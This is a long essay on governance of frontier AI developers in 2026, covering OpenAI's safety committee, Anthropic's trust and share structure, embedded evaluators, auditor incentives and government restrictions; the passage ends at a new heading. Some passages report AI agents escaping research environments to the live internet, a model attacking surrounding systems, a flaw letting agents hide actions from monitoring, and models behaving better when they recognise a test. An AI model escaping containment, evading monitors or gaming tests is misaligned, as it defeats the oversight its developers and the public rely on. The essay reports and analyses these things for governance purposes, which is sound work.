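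The release of Astra is harder to classify. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release, and that its most advanced cyber abilities would at first be available only to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials, and Astra never did.

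The results are encouraging, but OpenAI's own staff designed and reported the comparison. The model might also have behaved better than usual if it recognised the test. The committee could have halted this release, so it presumably reviewed the evidence, probably in much the same form. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company's research staff explained the restrictions to reporters, and OpenAI did not say publicly whether the committee had approved them.

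OpenAI paused training later that month after a model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. Before resuming, the company had teams of agents attack its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Some agents escaped and reached the live internet, and staff then fixed the weaknesses they had used.

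OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A committee deciding whether to resume training would have wanted that verification first, but nobody has said whether OpenAI's safety committee was asked about the restart.

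Altman said GPT-6.1 Astra would not have been good for users anyway, and the researchers' test results were poor, which suggests that management stopped the release before the committee needed to vote. The committee may still have influenced the decision, without any visible sign, if managers expected it to refuse.

OpenAI's managers deserve some credit for accepting these delays. But their caution in 2026 is weak evidence of what the committee would do if the managers became less cautious. OpenAI could easily provide better evidence by stating, for each major release or restart, whether the committee voted, what it saw and whether anyone dissented. It could start with the annual report that the agreements require it to publish.

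### Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI's committee still has stronger published powers than any comparable board body at Google, Meta or xAI. At Google, the councils that review DeepMind's safety plans are part of management, below the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control most of its shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chair, also controls most of its shareholder votes, so a director who opposed him over a release could lose her seat at the next election.

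SpaceX, which Musk controls, acquired xAI in 2026, so he would have the final say in a dispute there. Campbell conceded at the trial that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. All three companies have promised an independent board committee under the White House Accord, but that committee would have no vote on releases. Their boards therefore currently offer even less protection against a determined chief executive than OpenAI's does.

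### What one committee can and cannot do

Speed is a good argument for a single committee. Five people can hold an emergency call the same evening, whereas two boards with separate staff might need weeks to agree on a release. The advantage is smaller for accidents during training, because no board committee can reliably meet within the 30 minutes that OpenAI's staff have to deal with the most serious alerts. In those cases, the committee should set the rules in advance and decide whether work may resume.

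A single committee should also make responsibility clear, because the public knows whom to blame if Kolter and his colleagues approve a dangerous model. But this works only if people know that the committee approved it. For most decisions in 2026, outsiders cannot tell whether to hold the committee or Altman responsible, so OpenAI has the structure of a single deciding body without much of the accountability.

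The third advantage is that one committee can see all the risks together. This has become more important since OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Next Web notes, however, that a central risk function can become a place where people file warnings instead of acting on them. The committee could have the same problem if staff thought that briefing it ended their own responsibility.

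Despite these advantages, the committee depends on management for its evidence. Suppose its five members each read a file correctly 70% of the time. If one file in ten is misleading, as in the earlier example, their majority will be right 77% of the time. If managers select the evidence so that one file in four is misleading, that falls to about 67%. A single member whose files were never misleading would do better, at 70%. Adding another director would therefore help less than improving what all of them read.

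The most useful reform would give the committee its own investigators, with access to raw test results and the power to order new tests. OpenAI could do this without changing its legal structure. Under the California agreement, the company must already lend the Foundation the employees and technology it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board has the final say if the two disagree about what is reasonable. Employees on loan might worry about their careers when they returned, so some investigators should come from outside the company. Even then, the committee's independence would depend on the Foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the company.

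## Who appoints and removes the overseers

A body that has no vote on a release can still influence it by choosing the people who do. Suppose seven directors agree on how risky each model is but differ in how much risk they will accept. Under majority rule, the outcome always matches the vote of the fourth most cautious director, because the three less cautious directors will also approve any model she approves, and the three more cautious ones will also reject any model she rejects.

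In the earlier example, society would accept a risk of about 1% and the developer about 9%. If three directors share society's limit and three share the developer's, the seventh director's limit becomes the board's. If a model's risk is 5%, a seventh director who accepts up to 4% will refuse it, and one who accepts up to 6% will approve it. Whoever appoints the seventh director may therefore determine the board's decision before anyone has trained the model.

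The power to remove directors mostly affects decisions before they are made, because a director who wants to keep her seat will consider how the people who can dismiss her would react to a release. Those people need to hear about a release before it happens, since dismissing her afterwards does nothing for anyone the model has harmed. Neither the power to appoint directors nor the power to remove them improves the evidence the board receives, and a carefully chosen board is as vulnerable to misleading evidence as any other.

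Anthropic has gone furthest in using appointment as a check. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust exists mainly to choose directors.

### The original design

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, and that the trust would give directors a reason to consider people other than shareholders. Five trustees with no financial interest in the company would hold a special class of shares, Class T, with the power to elect and remove some of the directors.

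Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust, describe its role on the board in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would start with one of five board seats and gain a second and then a third as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The company phased in the seats because it wanted time to correct an experimental arrangement and thought that a young company often worked better with fewer people to consult.

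The trustees can also ask the company for any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidential information. This right matters because trustees who cannot see how directors are performing have little basis for replacing them.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Such short terms do less harm here than in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because fellow trustees, rather than executives, decide on renewals. Turnover has still been high. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees, of whom only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was among the original five. Paul Christiano, another of the original five, now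 sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers describe this as a failsafe that protects shareholders, and the required share was to grow as the trust gained power. Some reports put it at 85%, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' account gives a percentage. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) infers that the rule must be in the trust agreement because the company's charter contains no such override. Anthropic had not published that agreement when the post appeared in early October.

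### The founders' share

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion.

The founders' control was a late addition to the prospectus. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts and finds that the first gave the founders no special share and left control with the trust. A later draft added a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The company now has five classes of shares.

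| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
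| N | Partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Generally none | Yes |

Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of the seven can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot agree, which might happen if one left and the other six split evenly, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's.

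The founders also have a great deal of money at stake, while the trustees hold no equity. Each founder holds 241 to 245 million Class A shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, which weakens the financial motive, though they presumably still want the company they built to succeed.

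The Class F share may also change who can use the failsafe against the trust. If it counts in such a vote, outside investors cannot reach any supermajority without the founders. If the threshold really is 85%, the founders would need the Class F share plus about 70% of the Class A votes, some of which they already hold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Either way, a rule that the lawyers described as protecting shareholders would now mainly benefit the founders.

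### The seventh director

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fully controls three of the company's seven board seats, although it is often said to elect four directors. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* explains that other shareholders elect another three, and the founders have a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

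Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts any "controlled company". Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. The exemption allows a founder to help block the trust's nominee.

If the trust and the founders disagree about who should fill an empty seat, it stays empty. The founders cannot install their own candidate, because the trust makes the nomination, and the committee can keep rejecting the trust's candidates. The side that can more easily tolerate an empty seat will have the stronger bargaining position. A sitting director who has disappointed the trust stays unless the committee agrees to remove her.

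An empty board seat favors the founders when the board is divided over a release. Anthropic's executives make release decisions, so the board would have to pass a motion to stop one. If the trust's three directors want to stop a release and the other three do not, the 3–3 tie defeats the motion and the release goes ahead. An empty seat would hurt the founders more when the executives need the board's approval, for example to issue new shares, because a tie would then block them.

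Under the rules before Anthropic's listing, the chief executive could break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, as loops describes. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust-appointed directors, two founders and a director elected by investors. If the board had split three to three along those lines, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided the result. Nobody has reported such a split, but the trust went without the majority it had a right to for about five months because it had not filled the seat.

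If the casting vote survived the listing, the founders have little reason to accept a seventh director more cautious than they are. A Delaware board ordinarily chooses the members of its own committees, but the trust would need four votes to replace the nominating committee and has only three until it fills the disputed seat. A simple reform would seat the trust's nominee automatically after, say, 60 days of disagreement. The founders could then no longer block a nominee by waiting, and would have to persuade the trust to choose someone else.

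### What the trust can do about one model

The trust must receive advance notice of certain actions, including a transfer of a sufficiently capable model, which presumably includes handing the weights to another company. An ordinary release, in which Anthropic keeps the model on its own computers and sells access, does not appear to require notice. The trustees could still learn of such a release by using their right to information.

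They also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trust's most direct power over a model may be the veto that Mowshowitz finds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company's charter doesn't protect that veto the way it protects the Class T share.

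NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the powers set out in the prospectus do not allow the trust to directly dismiss the chief executive. The trust also cannot tell directors how to vote. Suppose the trustees hear on Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is unsafe. They can ask for the test results and urge the executives to wait. If that fails, they can ask their three directors to propose a delay, but those directors will need a fourth vote. If the three directors favour the release, the trustees can replace them, but this takes time and still yields only three votes.

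The trust has some influence closer to the technical work, through the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both appear to owe their seats to the trust. Narasimhan, at least, comes from an industry in which regulators can refuse a product. But KSL does not report that the committee can halt a release, as OpenAI's can, and its two members cannot form a majority if they disagree. Anthropic could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing which decisions the committee has the authority to make.

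### Is the trust too weak?

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust cannot determine directors' everyday decisions and "may not be able to remove a majority" of them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it never expected the trust to intervene in everyday decisions and had designed it for rare, extreme events. For example, the trust could ensure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if that means losing the race to market. This is a good answer for decisions about pricing or hiring, but it is less convincing for releases because a release that looked routine could lead to a catastrophe.

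Mowshowitz objects instead that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The present trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, an economist and an astrophysicist. In their defence, appointing directors mostly requires judging people, and Bernanke, the economist, has run an institution that had to make unpopular decisions. Daniela Amodei praised the astrophysicist, Christopher Stubbs, for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". But the trustees also need to notice when a director has misjudged a technical risk. The trust had one vacancy in October 2026, and a specialist in AI safety would have been an obvious choice to fill it.

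That vacancy arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But his successors now know that the company may offer them a senior post, which could make them reluctant to annoy its executives. Anthropic could address this by agreeing not to hire trustees until a few years after they leave the trust.

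The main argument for the founders' share is that it protects the company from its investors. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could not easily have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders, however high the offer. This protection is valuable because the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and shareholders may object to any pause that leaves this capacity idle.

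But the same share makes the founders harder to restrain if they misjudge a risk. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well keep that promise, but the trust matters most if he or a successor breaks it.

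Gadinis also thinks that the openness expected of a listed company could be as powerful as anything in Anthropic's structure. Investors will ask questions, and the company will want their trust. That should help, but investors are likely to ask mostly about risks to the value of their shares, and they might be much less interested in dangers that fall mainly on other people.

The trust's position could improve later, because the Class F share will disappear once enough founders have left, though it has no fixed expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. The board will also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an investor would have to win at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors. But if the founders stay for another decade, the trust could gain its full power only after the company had made its riskiest decisions.

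### The OpenAI Foundation's stronger power

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That answer would have reassured investors, but it is less reassuring to anyone who hopes the trust could remove a reckless chief executive.

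The OpenAI Foundation has more formal power. Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in 2025, it alone appoints the operating company's directors, and it can remove them. It does not need the consent of a founder-controlled committee.

But because the two boards overlap so much, most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors for approving a dangerous model would be the people who had approved it. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the board they help to choose, so they would not be judging their own decisions, but they can replace only three of its seven members by themselves. It would be better to give outsiders like Anthropic's trustees undisputed control of a majority of the seats.

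Even those outsiders would need support inside the company, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Anthropic's employees could pressure the trust by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right about the Class E shares, employees could also vote with the founders to overrule the trust.

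## Outside evaluators and auditors

Directors and trustees who want to question a release usually have to rely on evidence that managers chose. Outside evaluators and auditors who decide which tests to run and which records to read can make that evidence less misleading without taking away anyone's vote on the release.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures rather than the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so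 no test of the final version could have caught it. An embedded evaluator might have caught it. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with access to its models and systems.

An outside evaluator can change a developer's decision without having the power to block it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and that an evaluator reports a serious problem in 60% of unsafe models and, mistakenly, in 5% of safe ones. A serious finding raises the risk to about 39%, and even the developer in the earlier example, which tolerates 9%, would then refuse. A clean report lowers the risk to 2.2%. But if a weak warning raised the risk only to 7%, the developer would still approve the model, even though society, with its limit of about 1%, would refuse it.

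### Access, publication, certification and stopping

People often speak of "independent evaluation" as one thing, but an outsider can hold any of four quite different powers.

| Power | What the outsider can do | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Examine models, records and staff | Ignore the findings and keep them private |
| Publication | Tell the public what the examination found | Go ahead anyway |
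| Certification | Declare that a model or practice meets a standard | Go ahead without a certificate, unless a law or contract requires one |
| Stopping | Prevent or halt a run or release | Appeal, or try to change the rules |

In November 2025 METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the report, so readers could at least take it into account. The same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* described the company's use of independent evaluations, outside reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts. This outside work could improve OpenAI's decisions, but OpenAI still made them.

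METR had better terms in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot on the risks from AI agents inside their companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance is useful because without it a reader can't tell whether a company has cut a detail about its hardware or the main finding.

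An outside evaluator can publish one worrying result after a week's work, but to certify that a company's monitoring is adequate, she must have looked everywhere a serious failure might be. In 2026, embedded evaluators have access and a partial right to publish, but no developer has given them the power to stop anything.

### The September promises

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the speed of AI development, and pledged that Anthropic would host them. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) interpreted the key phrase, "employee-like access", as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that the evaluators might achieve little if their findings had no influence on the companies'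 decisions.

Nobody had settled what employee-like access meant in practice. Nine days after Amodei's essay, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper examined seven questions that an agreement has to cover, including how long evaluators stay, what they may disclose and whom they can turn to in a dispute. It recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommended that evaluators start with how developers monitor and restrict their own agents and with the models' alignment.

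METR made a more specific proposal in October. It wanted evaluators of unreleased models ideally to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, Mother Jones reports. This standard is sensible because a company already knows what its own safety researchers need. METR envisaged a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and, according to Mowshowitz, also asked to analyse internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example.

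### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The first three are research organisations that evaluate AI models, and Goodfire is a company that studies models' internal workings.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
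| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is still to be agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will also publish findings |

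Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits of its own work as essential. Apollo will need that right because its access is narrow. It may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them, which would probably deter an engineer who was worried about her own manager.

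OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule on conversations is stricter. Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alarm. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule is fair to OpenAI because it keeps rumours out of the report, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of facts that nobody wrote down.

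Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms that are restrictive for the public and rather good for OpenAI's directors. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant any extra access they request, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI, but it cannot publish any results about such models, which are the ones the public knows least about.

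The complete version, however, goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee. An unredacted report that managers did not write is close to what the committee's members most need. The report would be even more independent if the committee, rather than the company, approved the staff and decided on requests for access. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, should also cover how test results affect release decisions.

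### Employee-level access and its substitutes

These agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than METR had proposed. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem long before anyone writes a report about it. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees.

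Mowshowitz's more basic criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This is a serious omission, because a model could pass every alignment test even if its developer skipped a required review before deploying it internally.

OpenAI replied that there is no standard for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims. Some caution is justified, because outsiders with wide access could leak trade secrets or give an attacker another way in, and a six-week pilot is a reasonable place to find out which restrictions are unnecessary. But METR and GovAI had each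 published a detailed starting point before OpenAI announced its terms, so the lack of an agreed standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these terms.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed thought the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and he called the promise an "awkward overpromise". The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, so they are not neutral judges of it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed them for sharing information improperly in work with outsiders. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

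When an evaluator's access is narrow, a clean report is very weak evidence that a model is safe. In the example above, the evaluator found a problem in 60% of unsafe models, and a clean report lowered the risk from 5% to 2.2%. If she can examine only a quarter of the places where a problem might be, she will find one in 15% of unsafe models, and a clean report lowers the risk only to 4.3%. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale's researchers have said that the limits on Apollo could leave it unable to reach a definitive finding. A serious problem would be just as alarming if a narrow search found it, so these pilots are much better suited to raising an alarm than to giving reassurance.

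### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has come closer to the original promise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

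METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how it builds its models. METR may then say what kind of material it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. By contrast, an assessor at OpenAI may be unable to publish what an employee told it, even if the conversation included no trade secrets.

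METR is so far the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can still publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. These levels are sensible, since a specialist who tests a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need to read the company's messages. But readers need to know an evaluator's level before deciding how much to infer from its silence on a subject.

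Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence. Bank inspectors work for a government, and a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is there by invitation.

### Three investigators and six days

Evaluators need enough time to make use of their access. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher investigated the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days on site, though they could do some of the analysis elsewhere.

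The three had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also admitted that the three lacked good ways to understand what many AI agents working together were doing and trying to achieve.

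A small team can describe common behaviour quite well and still miss something rare and dangerous. If three people each read a transcript every five minutes for eight hours a day, they will read 1,728 in six days, less than 2% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag in a week. If one transcript in 1,000 shows a certain kind of misbehaviour and the team reads at random, it has an 82% chance of seeing at least one example. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance falls to 16%.

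Even unreliable AI agents can help investigators. Suppose 100,000 transcripts contain ten serious cases, and agents read them all, catch half of the serious cases and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. The investigators could check the roughly 1,005 flagged transcripts in under four days. They would find five of the ten cases, whereas reading at random for the same time would probably turn up none. But nobody would look at the other five. If the agents ran on the same model as the agents under investigation, the two might also share blind spots, so investigators should read a random sample of the transcripts their agents dismissed.

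The November agreements are a large improvement in this respect. Apollo's six people will have about 500 working days between them, even if OpenAI decides whom they may talk to. But Apollo has to look for subversion that may not have occurred, while the Hugging Face team had the advantage of investigating a known event, with a definite beginning and a victim who could say what had happened.

### Laws about auditors

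Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw all this access. American states have begun to legislate, but their laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The public can therefore learn whether a developer uses outside assessors, but the law gives those assessors no right of access. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

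Anthropic supported both of those and Illinois's SB 315. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups the three as transparency bills and reports that by June 2026 Amodei no longer thought they went far enough. He wanted the law to require qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government agency able to act on the results.

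Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have used the certificate as a defence if sued over harm the model had caused. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them.

Certification under SB 813 would have protected developers against lawsuits. If several bodies can issue such a certificate, a developer has good reason to choose the most lenient, and the lenient ones will get most of the work. A register like AB 1405's would help the state exclude dishonest auditors, but developers could still choose the most lenient of the honest ones. A good audit law would also have to specify what the auditor sees. If it requires only "an audit", a company can comply by showing the auditor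 its written policies, though whether anyone followed them may matter more. To assess the risks described here, the auditor would need access to at least the raw test results, the monitoring records, the models in internal use, and company staff whom the auditor chooses.

### Who pays and who picks

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it access and computing credits for its research. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, equipment and workspace. Refusing fees removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an organisation whose work depends on access to frontier models still risks losing that access if it angers the companies that grant it.

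The commercial arrangements are more troubling. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess, a standard Accenture clearly fails. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire might expect another offer from OpenAI, its client.

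Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million from a developer over the next few years, and a harsh report would halve its chance of keeping the work. An honest but harsh report would then cost it $5 million in expected income. If a second reviewer would catch a false report one time in ten, the penalty for lying must exceed $50 million to outweigh that loss. But if the developer has no say in who audits it next, a harsh report costs the auditor nothing, and a modest penalty is enough to deter lying.

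*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that tested this idea on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories that had to undergo regular audits. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff revisited some of the factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

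Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution, which suggests that the false reports had been allowing real violations to continue.

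This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who pays and picks them, and there is little reason to think that AI auditors would be different. But the researchers changed several things together, so the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Repeating a measurement is easier at a chimney than at an AI developer. A second team could rerun a random tenth of an evaluator's tests on a saved copy of the model, but rechecking a judgement that a company's monitoring is good enough would be much harder, because two honest experts might disagree.

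Gujarat also had many qualified auditors, whereas perhaps a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Choosing at random among three of them would still prevent a developer from rewarding a favourable report with next year's contract. But if each audits every developer in turn, all three would soon have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Developers also have legitimate security concerns about who enters their buildings. They could keep a right to object to particular people, provided that somebody else decides whether the objection is genuine.

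Central payment would be easier to apply to AI audits. Each developer could pay into a fund in proportion to its spending on computing power, and a public body could use the fund to hire auditors. Congress or a state would probably have to require this, since a developer that dislikes its auditor could otherwise stop paying. Gujarat's regulator could also order a polluting factory to close, which gave the owners a reason to care about an accurate reading. An AI developer can receive an equally accurate report on a model and release the model anyway.

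## Governments that can hold back or withdraw a model

A government, unlike an auditor, can keep a model off the market against its developer's wishes. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic withdraw a model three days after its release, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to restrict a new one from the start. Congress had passed no law requiring developers to seek approval, but for those weeks neither company could freely sell its best model without the government's consent.

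### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for testing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models the scheme covered. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials would choose together. Under one clause, nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

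*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

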